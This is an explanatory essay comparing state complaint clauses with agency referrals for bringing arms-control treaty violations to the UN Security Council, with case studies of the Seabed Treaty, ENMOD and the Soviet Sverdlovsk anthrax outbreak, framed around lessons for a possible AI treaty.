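# State complaints and agency referrals: two ways of bringing treaty violations to the UN Security Council, and what they suggest for an AI treaty

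## Two routes from a suspected treaty breach to the Security Council

Arms control treaties, in which states agree to limit or give up certain weapons, have no police force to enforce them. When one party suspects another of cheating, its most serious option usually goes through the United Nations Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Treaties provide two main ways to bring a suspected violation before the Council.

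Under a complaint clause, any state party that suspects another of violating the treaty may take the matter to the Security Council on its own authority and with its own evidence. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 works this way. Under agency referral, inspectors from the permanent technical staff (the secretariat) of an international organisation look for violations, and a governing board of member states decides, normally by a vote, whether to report the offender to the Council. The oldest example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Diplomats often talk of "referring" a state, but Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, points out that the agency's legal texts use only the word "reporting".

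The two designs differ in who has the right to formally start a noncompliance case. Governments that wanted an international AI treaty would have to give someone that right, and the older treaties are the closest thing to evidence about what would happen once they did.

### Five steps

On either route, a case passes through five steps. Somebody suspects a violation, somebody collects evidence, and somebody concludes that the evidence shows a violation. A formal conclusion by an authorised body is called a noncompliance finding. Somebody then sends the case to the Council, which decides what to do, if anything.

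| Step | Complaint clause | Agency referral |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | A state party | Inspectors, or a state that tips them off |
| Collection of evidence | The same state, mostly with its own intelligence | The secretariat, through inspections, samples and records |
| Finding | No formal finding; the complaining state draws its own conclusion | The governing board |
| Referral | The complaining state | The governing board, or a conference of all member states |
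| Council decision | The Council's 15 members | The Council's 15 members |

Under a complaint clause, one government does almost all the work before the Council meets. Its satellites and sensors (which arms control lawyers call "national technical means") detect signs of a possible breach, its analysts assemble the file, its ministers conclude that a breach has occurred, and its ambassador delivers the complaint. When an agency makes the referral, people with different employers share this work, though the first suspicion may still come from a government that passes intelligence to the inspectors, often without revealing its source.

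Finding a state in noncompliance and referring it to the Security Council are separate decisions, though they often happen within days of each other. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) divides the IAEA's procedure into numbered steps and notes that the later ones can happen all at once or one after another. The IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025. It reported Iran to the Council 15 months later, in September 2026, and needed a second resolution to do so, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026).

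### How the Council votes

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the 15-member Council. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each Council member has one vote. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, any decision needs nine votes in favour. A permanent member can also veto a decision on anything other than procedure by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but doesn't want to block it can abstain, and the resolution still passes if it has nine votes, as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains.

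Even without a veto, a Security Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes. If all five permanent members agree, they still need the support of four of the ten elected members, and any seven members can block a decision by withholding their support. A weak complaint can therefore fail for lack of votes, without any veto.

The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, and the most useful of these for an accuser is the decision to put a subject on the agenda. In December 2017 China called a procedural vote to try to stop the Council from discussing human rights in North Korea. China lost the vote, and the Council held the discussion for the fourth year running, according to *In Hindsight* (2018) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Procedural votes are uncommon. In *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, Sievers and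 Daws (2025) count 32 at formal meetings up to August 2025, eight of them in 2024.

The Charter does not define "procedural". In 1949 the General Assembly recommended a list of matters that the Council should treat as procedural, which Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* describes. Where members still disagree, any of the permanent five can veto the decision that a matter is procedural, and then veto the matter itself. The online companion to Sievers and Daws's handbook, *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, explains this "double veto" with a Polish delegate's remark at an early meeting that "whether the matter is procedural or not is not a procedural matter".

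Council members and most legal scholars treat the opening of an investigation as a substantive decision, which a permanent member can veto. Under these rules, a state with a grievance against a permanent member or one of its close allies can usually get a public debate, but it cannot get an inquiry if that permanent member vetoes it.

### What the Council can decide

The Council's options depend on which part of the Charter it uses. Chapter VI deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes. Under United Nations Charter Article 34, which sits in that chapter, the Council may investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, in order to determine whether its continuance is likely to endanger peace. Nobody has to show beforehand that a threat to peace exists; finding out is the purpose of the investigation. Beyond that, the Council's tools under Chapter VI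 are mostly recommendations. It can call on the parties to negotiate, suggest a procedure, or propose terms. (A party to a dispute is supposed to abstain from Chapter VI votes, a duty that Council members have long neglected.)

The Security Council can impose binding measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order states to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations with the offender, and it may turn to military force if it considers such sanctions inadequate. UN members have agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, so they must comply with a Chapter VII sanctions order even if they disagree with it.

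The Security Council acts on arms control treaties only through its general responsibility for peace and security. It has no specific mandate to police them, and breaking one is not in itself one of the grounds in Article 39 of the UN Charter. The Council therefore need not treat an agency's finding of noncompliance as a threat to peace, and it can find such a threat even when no state has broken a treaty.

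After a state complaint, the Security Council would naturally investigate under Chapter VI and then, if the findings are bad enough, impose measures under Chapter VII. A permanent member can block either stage. When an agency refers a case, its inspectors have already examined the facts, so the Council can often skip the vote on an investigation. This is particularly useful when the accused state has an ally among the permanent five that would rather the facts stayed unclear, but any permanent member can still veto sanctions.

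### What a complaint clause adds

Under Article 35 of the United Nations Charter, any UN member may bring any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, to the attention of the Security Council or the General Assembly. The member need not be a party to the dispute. A government that suspects its neighbour of building a forbidden weapon could therefore go to the Council even if the treaty banning that weapon had no complaint clause.

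The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) forbids states to use natural processes, such as the weather, as weapons against each other. Its wording suggests two main reasons to include a complaint clause in a treaty. First, a state that complains "should" provide all relevant information and "all possible evidence" that the accusation is sound. Article 35 of the UN Charter contains no such expectation. Second, every party promises in advance to cooperate with any investigation that the Council opens on the basis of the complaint. Without this promise, a state bound only by the Charter could try to keep investigators out by arguing that the Council had made a request rather than a binding decision.

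Both additions are weaker than they look. The evidence standard is worded as a "should", and a state that files a complaint with little evidence faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. The standard is probably most useful to the other Council members, who can cite it as an agreed expectation when they reject a complaint. The duty to cooperate begins only once the Council has voted to investigate, and a permanent member can block that vote.

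The clauses also differ in how sure the accuser must be. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a party may complain when it "finds" that another is in breach. Under ENMOD, it needs only "reason to believe" so. The 1971 ban on nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative as *Seabed Treaty*, requires the parties to consult first and lets one of them go to the Council if "a serious question" remains. These differences affect tone more than access, because a state can always go to the Council under Article 35.

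Treaty drafters who prefer agency referral cannot really abolish state complaints, because the right to make them comes with UN membership. They can only decide whether to set expectations about evidence and cooperation for those complaints, and whether to also create an agency.

### Who decides inside an agency

At most inspection agencies, including the IAEA, inspectors establish the facts, and a body of states decides whether those facts amount to a violation and whether to refer the case to the Security Council.

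At the IAEA the split is between the secretariat and the 35-member Board of Governors. Under the IAEA Statute the staff may not take instructions from any government, but their head, the Director General, works under the board's authority, and the board makes the finding and the report. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, describes the board as "a political body" in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. The governors take their instructions from the same capitals as the diplomats on the Security Council, and Jenkins thinks it useful that governments can exercise political judgment in both places. The board exercised such judgment in 2004, when it chose not to make a finding of noncompliance after inspectors reported undeclared South Korean experiments with nuclear material.

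Other agencies follow the same pattern. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), 41 elected states supervise the Technical Secretariat, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*. *CWC Treaty Article 12* gives the conference of all the parties the power to bring cases "of particular gravity" to the UN. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, also gives this power to its conference of states or, in urgent cases, to a smaller council of states, according to a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists.

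A partial exception came in 2020, when an OPCW investigation team went well beyond collecting samples and reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the first time the organisation's own staff had formally charged a member with breaking the ban on using chemical weapons. It was still up to the 41 states on the Executive Council to decide what to do next.

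Staff can also influence a case by deciding what to bring to the board. Findlay reports that when governments disagreed in 2003 about how to describe Iran's conduct, the IAEA's lawyers concluded that the Director General had discretion over whether and when to report noncompliance. Officials can therefore hold a case back or press it forward, but they cannot refer it to the Security Council unless governments vote to do so.

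### Judging the two routes

Three tests help in comparing the routes: quality of evidence, politicization and disuse.

Quality of evidence concerns whether the information behind an accusation justified it. This can be partly judged at the time by who gathered the material, whether anyone outside the accusing government could check it, and whether inspectors reached the site. The best measure is whether later inspections, archives or confessions confirmed the accusation, but that can take decades. A government with good evidence may also present a weak case because publishing the evidence would expose its source.

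Politicization means that alliances and rivalries, more than evidence, determine whether a case starts and how it ends. One sign of this is states voting along the same lines whatever the inspectors report. Findlay finds that support on the IAEA board for declaring a state in noncompliance steadily declined from case to case, and he treats this as evidence of a growing split between Western governments and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. But he also notes that the cases had become more technical, the data more ambiguous and the accused states more inclined to support each other. Any of these could lead an honest board member to abstain. Comparing two cases with similar facts in which the accused states had different allies would reveal more than a trend in votes, but such pairs are rare.

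Disuse, where states suspect a violation but leave an available procedure unused, is the easiest of the three to count but also to misread. The number of complaints under a treaty is usually public, but not how often a state had reason to make one. A clause that has drawn no complaints in fifty years may have failed. It may also belong to a treaty that bans something no government wanted to do, or it may have deterred the one government that was tempted. Violations could have gone undetected, in which case the weakness lies in detection and a different trigger would not have helped. States could also have settled the matter through quiet consultations before anyone needed the Council.

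The most telling evidence therefore comes from cases where a government accuses another of a breach, in public or in documents that surface later, but does not file a complaint. A complaint clause produces no paperwork until a state uses it, while agencies leave a somewhat better record. According to the Arms Control Association article, IAEA staff find far more violations than they bring to the board as formal cases, and the lesser ones may appear only in an annual report on inspections. Observers can compare the number of referrals with the violations recorded there.

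## The Seabed Treaty and ENMOD: complaint clauses that were never used

As far as the public record shows, no government has used the complaint clauses in the Seabed Treaty of 1971 or in ENMOD, the 1977 ban on environmental warfare. Both treaties grew out of joint American and Soviet drafts and date from the same decade as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has a similar clause. The main difficulty is interpreting the lack of complaints.

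### What the Seabed Treaty bans, and how a party could complain

In the 1960s, as ocean technology improved, governments began to worry that the nuclear powers would install missiles on the ocean floor. NTI's *Seabed Treaty Text* bars parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed more than twelve miles from a coast. The ban extends to launchers and other facilities "specifically designed" for storing, testing or using such weapons. It does not restrict a coastal state inside its own twelve-mile zone, and it does not cover submarines. The American delegate told the negotiating committee in Geneva in 1969 that a submarine resting on the bottom would count as a ship. The superpowers already carried nuclear missiles in submarines, which can move and hide, so they gave up little by agreeing not to build fixed launchers.

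Article III sets out what a party can do if it suspects another of cheating:

1. It may observe the other state's activities on the seabed, as long as it does not interfere with them.
2. If "reasonable doubts" remain, the two states consult.
3. If consultation fails, the doubting state notifies all the other parties. The states concerned then cooperate on whatever further checks they can agree on, possibly including an inspection, and the state that started the process circulates a report.
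4. If a serious question still remains, a party may refer the matter to the Security Council.

Inspection requires agreement, so a suspected state can refuse it. But if inquiries among the parties fail to identify an object's owner, the inquiring state may inspect it after inviting others in the region to take part. A government that admitted owning a suspicious structure would therefore have more protection than one that denied it.

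The treaty's text puts referral to the Security Council last, but the Soviet delegate told the committee in April 1970 that any party could apply directly to the Council without consulting anyone. UN members already have that right under Article 35 of the UN Charter.

### Who could check the ocean floor

In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on all military uses of the seabed, with every installation open to inspection on a reciprocal basis, according to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*. The United States wanted to ban only weapons of mass destruction. It considered surveillance systems on the seabed essential for tracking submarines and argued that inspecting for every kind of weapon would be nearly impossible. The joint draft the two governments presented that October followed the American position on both scope and inspection. It gave parties a "right to verify" and a duty to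 consult, but no right to enter an installation, and it did not mention the Security Council.

The United States defended such light checks by arguing that cheating would be obvious. As FAS summarises the argument, any structure able to handle nuclear weapons would be large and elaborate, installing it would be hard to conceal, and nobody would break the treaty to install just one or two weapons. The American delegate added that opening an installation under deep-sea pressure could kill people, and that observers could recognise a nuclear facility from the outside.

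Smaller states were not convinced. India's delegate asked how anyone could exercise a right to verify if a nuclear power could keep its seabed activities secret and its installations closed. Canada offered the most detailed alternative in a working paper. A state with doubts about another's activities would observe them, consult the other state, give notice of an inspection and, if the other state would not cooperate, go to the Security Council. The Canadian delegate, George Ignatieff, conceded that parties could arguably go to the Council already under the UN Charter, but he thought an explicit clause would reassure them. Canada also wanted states without the necessary technology to be able to get help from another party or through the UN Secretary-General.

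The US delegate said it would be "a mistake" to hand verification to the UN and preferred informal consultation. The revised draft of April 1970 accepted nearly everything in Canada's later, softened proposals, including recourse to the Security Council, but left out the Secretary-General. The final treaty allows verification through "appropriate international procedures within the framework of the United Nations", but it doesn't create any such procedures. The practical option for a small state that suspected a violation was to ask a better-equipped state for help.

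This made the smaller parties' right to complain depend on other countries' intelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union were best able to survey the deep ocean, but they were also the most likely suspects. A country that suspected one of them could ask the other, which would probably have been glad to help, but it would have had no neutral way to check what it was told. At the treaty's first review conference in 1977, the Dutch delegate acknowledged that most of the countries in the room presumably lacked the means to detect a violation and relied on the great powers. He could accept that for a treaty of such limited scope, though not for more ambitious ones. Canada's delegate likewise warned against using Article III as a precedent for agreements of a different character.

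### ENMOD's complaint clause and its expert committee

ENMOD grew out of the Vietnam War, when the American military seeded clouds over Laos to make rain and sprayed herbicides over Vietnamese forests. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1975. The General Assembly approved an amended text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) in *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*.

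ENMOD bans hostile environmental modification only if it harms another party and has "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. The effects need to meet only one of these three criteria. The negotiators agreed that "widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means a period of months or about a season, and "severe" means serious disruption or harm to human life, natural resources or other assets.

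ENMOD lets a party complain to the Council without consulting first, but the party may struggle to gather the evidence that should accompany its complaint. A poor country hit by an unusual flood, for example, may be unable to show that somebody caused it. To help in such cases, Article V lets any party ask the UN Secretary-General for a Consultative Committee of Experts, which the Secretary-General must convene within a month. Every party may appoint an expert, and the Secretary-General or a representative chairs the committee. The experts can ask governments and international organisations for information, and the committee sends a summary of its findings of fact to the Secretary-General, who distributes it to all the parties.

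Under the treaty's annex, the experts may settle procedural questions by majority, but "There shall be no voting on matters of substance." The committee's summary must also include every view it heard. If nine experts concluded that a flood was artificial and a tenth, sent by the suspected state, insisted that it was natural, the summary would include both opinions, and the nine could not outvote the one. The committee therefore cannot find that a state violated the treaty. It also has no right to enter any state's territory.

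Still, the committee offers an accuser an inquiry that nobody can veto, which the Council may not offer. Even without a vote, a record of nine named experts disagreeing with one could be embarrassing, and it might supply much of the evidence that a complaint needs.

In 1977 Japan proposed a similar body for the Seabed Treaty, so that parties would have a fact-finding step before going to the Council. Canada was sympathetic, but the United States doubted that changes would be useful for the time being. The conference settled for a statement that parties could agree to set up expert groups.

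### Half a century without a complaint

The Seabed Treaty's 1977 review conference noted "with satisfaction" that no party had found it necessary to use the complaint and verification procedures of Article III, including consultation, in the treaty's first five years. The evidence for later years is less direct. Parties met again in 1983 and 1989 and endorsed the treaty both times, and in 1992 the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva negotiating forum, saw no need for a fourth review, according to NTI. It would probably have seen a need if a complaint had been pending.

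The record is clearer for ENMOD. In *ENMOD*, Murphy and Obregón Gieseken, two legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), write that the treaty has never led to a formal complaint or litigation. No party appears to have asked for the expert committee either. The parties have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. At the second, they agreed that the Secretary-General should ask the parties about holding a third if none had taken place by 2002. He asked in 2013 and needed ten favourable replies from more than seventy parties, but UNODA reports that he received fewer.

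### What the silence could mean

The simplest explanation is that neither treaty banned anything governments wanted to do, and it fits the Seabed Treaty well. A British minister argued in 1969 that states were unlikely to put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, because they would have to guard them constantly and service them often. In 1977 both superpowers said they knew of no violation. Each had the best available means of watching the other and good reason to publicise a breach, so their statements are fairly strong evidence that there was none to report.

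The same explanation partly fits ENMOD. American officials had privately concluded that weather modification had limited military uses and that giving up research on it would be no great loss. An AI treaty would probably restrict things that governments and companies already want badly, so drafters should be careful about taking reassurance from either case.

Violations may also have occurred without anyone noticing. Romania's delegate raised this concern in 1977, pointing out that states had no agreed way of sharing information about progress in undersea technology, which made it hard to be sure of anything. The Dutch delegate found it hard to believe that there had been no relevant developments. Undetected violations of the Seabed Treaty cannot be entirely ruled out, although a hidden nuclear installation would have had to escape a rival superpower's notice for years.

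Undetected cheating is a weaker explanation for why ENMOD's complaint clause was never used, because the damage that would break the treaty is large by definition. When an army burns, poisons or floods several hundred square kilometres, the damage is visible from space, though it might still be hard to prove that a drought was deliberate.

A complaint clause can also go unused because the suspected state never joined the treaty, as in the best-known possible violation of ENMOD.

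### The Kuwait oil fires

In early 1991, as a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, Iraqi forces attacked more than 800 Kuwaiti oil wells and set over 600 of them on fire. They also released between 4 and 11 million barrels of oil into the Persian Gulf, according to Nautilus' *Revisiting the Environmental Ruin of the First Gulf War*. The damage was visible even from space. According to a US Department of Defense timeline, a space shuttle crew photographed the smoke plumes and an oil slick in April, and the last well was capped on 6 November.

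Argentina called the destruction "a clear-cut example" of what ENMOD forbids, and at least three other states said much the same. But Iraq was not a party. The United Nations' official list of parties, *Convention sur l'interdiction d'utiliser des techniques de modification de l'environnement*, shows that Iraq signed on 15 August 1977 and never ratified. Kuwait had joined in January 1980, declaring that the treaty bound it only towards other parties. Article V allows complaints only about "any other State Party", so Kuwait could not use it to complain about Iraq.

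Even if Iraq had ratified ENMOD, lawyers could have disputed whether it had violated the treaty. Most lawyers then favoured a narrow reading, under which ENMOD applies only when a state turns a natural process into a weapon, for instance by triggering an earthquake. Setting oil wells on fire damages the environment but would not be covered under that reading.

Kuwait did not need the clause anyway, because the Council was already dealing with the invasion under Chapter VII, and its ceasefire terms made Iraq liable for environmental damage. Iraq's National Assembly formally accepted the terms in a letter that reached the UN on 6 April 1991 (Payne, *Legal liability for environmental damage*). Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Jordan then filed claims with a UN compensation commission, and most of their environmental claims concerned the fires and the spills. The commission wanted precise estimates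 and clear scientific evidence. Disputes over that evidence contributed to the dismissal of 94% of claims, according to *What can we learn from the UN post-war compensation system*, by the research charity Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS). If visible damage on this scale was so hard to document to the commission's satisfaction, ENMOD's request for "all possible evidence" could be a serious burden for an accuser working alone.

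The gap in membership can also leave the victim outside. In 2026, when American and Israeli forces bombed oil fields around Tehran, soot-filled rain fell on the city. The United States is a party to ENMOD, but Iran, like Iraq, signed in 1977 and never ratified, so it can neither claim the treaty's protection nor complain under it. (Pollution that is merely a side effect of bombing falls outside the ban in any case.)

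### Dormant or dead

Murphy and Obregón Gieseken argue that ENMOD is dormant but still usable. It has 78 parties, including every permanent member of the Security Council except France. Any party can still request the expert committee, even if no review conference ever meets again. In October 2024 Nigeria and the member states of the European Union pledged to consider joining, although some EU members already belong. The two lawyers also think that technology has made the treaty more relevant. Schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight have made large-scale tampering with the climate easier to imagine, and satellites and citizen scientists have made environmental damage easier to document.

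Joanna Jarose, a legal scholar in Adelaide, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *ENMOD* (2025), arguing that ENMOD already covers crude methods such as setting fires and poisoning water, provided that the damage is deliberate and large enough. She reads the earthquakes and tsunamis in the negotiators' notes as examples of what would always break the treaty, not as the limit of what it covers. Her best evidence is that the 1992 review conference agreed that hostile use of herbicides could be a violation, because herbicides are a low-tech method and nothing in the text singles them out. But the preamble refers to "new means of warfare", and the same conference could not agree to extend its conclusion to other simple methods.

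The explanation for the lack of complaints depends on how ENMOD is read. If it covers only artificial earthquakes and hurricanes, nobody complained because nobody could do what it bans. If Jarose's broader reading is right, there have probably been violations between parties, and the victims did not use the clause. She suggests that China may have committed one by building military bases on coral reefs in the South China Sea, if the damage seriously harmed the resources of Vietnam, which is also a party. Russia and Ukraine are parties too, so the destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in 2023 is a better test than the Kuwait fires. The flood was plain to see and covered far more than several hundred square kilometres. If Russia destroyed the dam to flood the land below, Ukraine would have a respectable case on the broad reading.

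In both examples the suspected state has a veto, which Jarose, writing for the Lieber Institute, regards as the main obstacle to enforcement. The veto would explain why Vietnam or Ukraine might see little point in an ENMOD complaint, but not why neither has asked for the expert committee, which no veto can block. Perhaps their lawyers doubt the broad reading. The two governments may also expect little from a committee that cannot vote, or prefer to press their case elsewhere.

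Opinion seems to be moving slowly toward Jarose's view. The ICRC factsheet she quoted in 2025 described the treaty in terms of hurricanes, tidal waves and changes in climate. The May 2026 edition, ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*, adds "an upset in the ecological balance of a region" and cites the 1992 conclusion on herbicides. A wider reading would give more states grounds to complain, but they would still have to take their complaints to the Security Council.

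## The Biological Weapons Convention before 2022: Sverdlovsk and Cuba

The Biological Weapons Convention has a complaint clause much like those in the Seabed Treaty and ENMOD, but states had less excuse for not using it. The Soviet Union violated the Convention for years, and the United States suspected this by early 1980, but no state complained to the Security Council. The only formal proceeding in the Convention's first 47 years began in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of a biological attack, and it ended without a finding.

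### Consultation, complaint and no inspectors

The Convention opened for signature in April 1972, entered into force in March 1975 and now has 190 parties, according to NTI. It bars them from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring biological agents and toxins of "types and quantities" that have no protective or peaceful justification. It does not ban research, and a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine. Showing that a state has the bacterium does little to prove a breach, because a breach depends on the amount and the purpose.

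The Convention has no inspectorate to investigate either case. A party that suspects a violation can use two provisions. Article V commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems with the treaty, directly or through "appropriate international procedures within the framework of the United Nations". The Trench's *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'* (2018) calls the provision vague. That is fair, since it specifies no procedure, deadline or chair.

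Article VI is the complaint clause. As in ENMOD, the accuser should provide "all possible evidence", and every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. The Council must then tell the parties the results.

Britain started the negotiations in 1969 with a draft that included a complaint and investigation mechanism, according to NTI. One suggestion during the talks was that the permanent members of the Security Council should waive their veto, at least in votes on whether to investigate an alleged breach, but keep it for sanctions. The suggestion failed, and various parties have since complained that the Convention treats five countries more gently than the rest. A promise to waive the veto would not have changed the UN Charter, so a permanent member could probably still have cast a valid veto, though it would have had to break its promise publicly.

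The parties have used their review conferences, held about every five years, to fill in some of what Article V leaves out. Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher writing for The Trench (2022), traces the steps. In 1980 the parties agreed that any of them could request a consultative meeting of experts, open to all parties. In 1986 and 1991 they added a timetable. The request goes to the depositaries, the three governments that look after the treaty's paperwork (Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia). The depositaries must call an informal meeting within 30 days to make arrangements and a formal consultative meeting within 60. The meeting may ask for specialist help through the UN, and a party that remains dissatisfied may still go to the Council.

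### An outbreak in a closed city

The United States raised its most serious suspicion in March 1980, while the first review conference was in session in Geneva. In April and May 1979, people had died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million that was closed to foreigners. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but its spores can infect people through the skin, contaminated meat or, most dangerously, the lungs.

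Foreign governments learned of the outbreak slowly. In October 1979, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident, according to declassified files described in Wampler and Blanton (2001), *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military base in the city, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited. In October the CIA still considered the evidence too thin to blame a weapons facility.

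By March 1980 a committee of American intelligence agencies had concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active biological weapons programme at the site. The assessment, published as the US State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980), records one dissent. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but saw too little evidence that the facility was currently producing any.

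The American ambassador raised the matter with the Soviet foreign ministry on 17 March, and the ministry replied three days later. The US State Department's *Soviet Reply to Démarche on Sverdlovsk BW Incident* (1980) contains the embassy's translation of the reply. The ministry said that anthrax had broken out naturally among animals and that people had caught the intestinal form from meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. It said the outbreak therefore had nothing to do with the Convention, so the United States had no basis for asking about it.

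The second half of that answer showed a gap in Article V. The article requires parties to consult about problems with the Convention, but Moscow treated Sverdlovsk as a domestic public health matter. An accused state could thus avoid consultation by denying that an event concerned the Convention, which is what the consultation would have examined.

The US government did not have a next step ready. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reports that a State Department spokesman called the Soviet explanation "plausible" before senior officials said they were unsatisfied. When Earle, the head of the US arms control agency, briefed congressional leaders that month, Senator Frank Church asked what the administration would do if Moscow gave a negative answer. Earle replied that officials were giving "general consideration to any further steps" (Earle 1980, *Congressional Consultations on BW Convention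 Compliance Question*).

In October 1980 Secretary of State Edmund Muskie asked the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, for talks between technical experts, and hinted at "possible multilateral action" if the two governments could not settle the matter themselves. According to *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*, Dobrynin answered that they had discussed Sverdlovsk "hundreds of times" and that he saw no use in continuing.

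The Reagan administration then considered going to the Security Council but ranked it among its last options. An interagency paper of October 1981, released as the CIA's *CBW SIG Issues* (1981), counts six formal approaches to Moscow that had produced no satisfactory explanation. It recommended publicity in the UN General Assembly and a meeting of the Convention's parties before officials considered leaving the Convention or going to the Council, "an effort the Soviets will certainly veto". The United States neither left the Convention nor went to the Council. In 1989 it was still asking Moscow for "further clarification" about the Sverdlovsk facility, as a US State Department cable shows. By then Moscow was also asking about American biodefence research.

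### Mapping the victims against the wind

The Soviet account, which blamed tainted meat, seemed credible for a while. In 1988 two Soviet physicians toured the United States and presented figures for 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin. They reported 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time campaigner against biological weapons, arranged the tour. He had reviewed the American intelligence at the CIA's request and doubted it. He called the tainted-meat account "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

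Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. As president of Russia, he told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were right and that the outbreak came from an accident at a biological weapons installation. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the chairman of the committee he had created to oversee biological disarmament soon said he doubted that the infection came from the military site.

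Meselson finally got permission to work in the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. His team published its results in *Science* as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). Local medical officials told the team that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so they reconstructed the outbreak starting with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families. They also used gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, some hospital lists, and interviews about 43 of the dead and nine survivors. After discarding three doubtful names and adding one unidentified man, they counted 66 deaths, along with 11 survivors.

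They then worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April 1979. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. Sixty of these 66 had probably been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Beyond the city, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

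Five army reservists helped to fix the date. They lived and worked outside the affected area but had attended daytime classes at the base next to Compound 19, starting on Monday 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Records from the city's airport show that between those two dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed wind from that direction. Meselson and his colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from the compound during the day on 2 April. Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases lay along the path of the wind.

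Their work also explained why people kept falling ill until the middle of May. American analysts had assumed that inhaled spores would kill quickly, so they accepted part of the Soviet account and thought the later victims must have eaten contaminated meat. But experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks. Exposure on a single day could therefore explain the later cases, including a fatal one in which symptoms took 43 days to appear, the longest delay among those who died.

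The team was much less sure how much anthrax had escaped. Its estimates run from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, depending on how many spores it takes to kill a person. Wampler and Blanton report that American intelligence analysts thought pounds must have escaped. They also report that William Patrick, a veteran of the old US weapons programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the lower figure. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme who defected, said that Compound 19 made anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. In 1998, a Russian general still denied the whole account.

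### What Washington could have proved in 1980

In the spring of 1980 the United States could prove that anthrax had killed people in Sverdlovsk, because the Soviet government had admitted it. The United States also had reasonable circumstantial evidence that the spores came from Compound 19, but it could not prove that the Soviet Union had breached the Convention.

The intelligence committee tried to fill that gap by arguing from the number of victims that the facility must have held more anthrax than any peaceful purpose required. If Meselson's estimate is even roughly right, this argument fails, because less than a gram could have caused all the deaths and a vaccine laboratory might well hold that much. Even the 1994 study could not show what the compound had been doing. The proof that it was making weapons came from insiders, Yeltsin and Alibekov, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

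An American complaint would also have contained errors. A statement in the record of a US Senate (1980) hearing described an explosion and as many as 1,000 deaths. Much of the inside information came second-hand from Soviet doctors, whom Washington could hardly have named. Soviet diplomats would have had many points to dispute, even though the central accusation was true.

Waiting made the Sverdlovsk case harder to present. In September 1981 the United States announced that it had evidence of toxin attacks in Southeast Asia by the Soviet Union and its allies, using a substance that became known as "yellow rain". *Cuba BW allegations* (1997), by the verification research group VERTIC, cites strong evidence that the substance was bee droppings, though the US government stood by the charge. From then on American officials pressed the Sverdlovsk and yellow rain accusations together, so a complaint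 in 1982 would probably have tied a true allegation to a false one.

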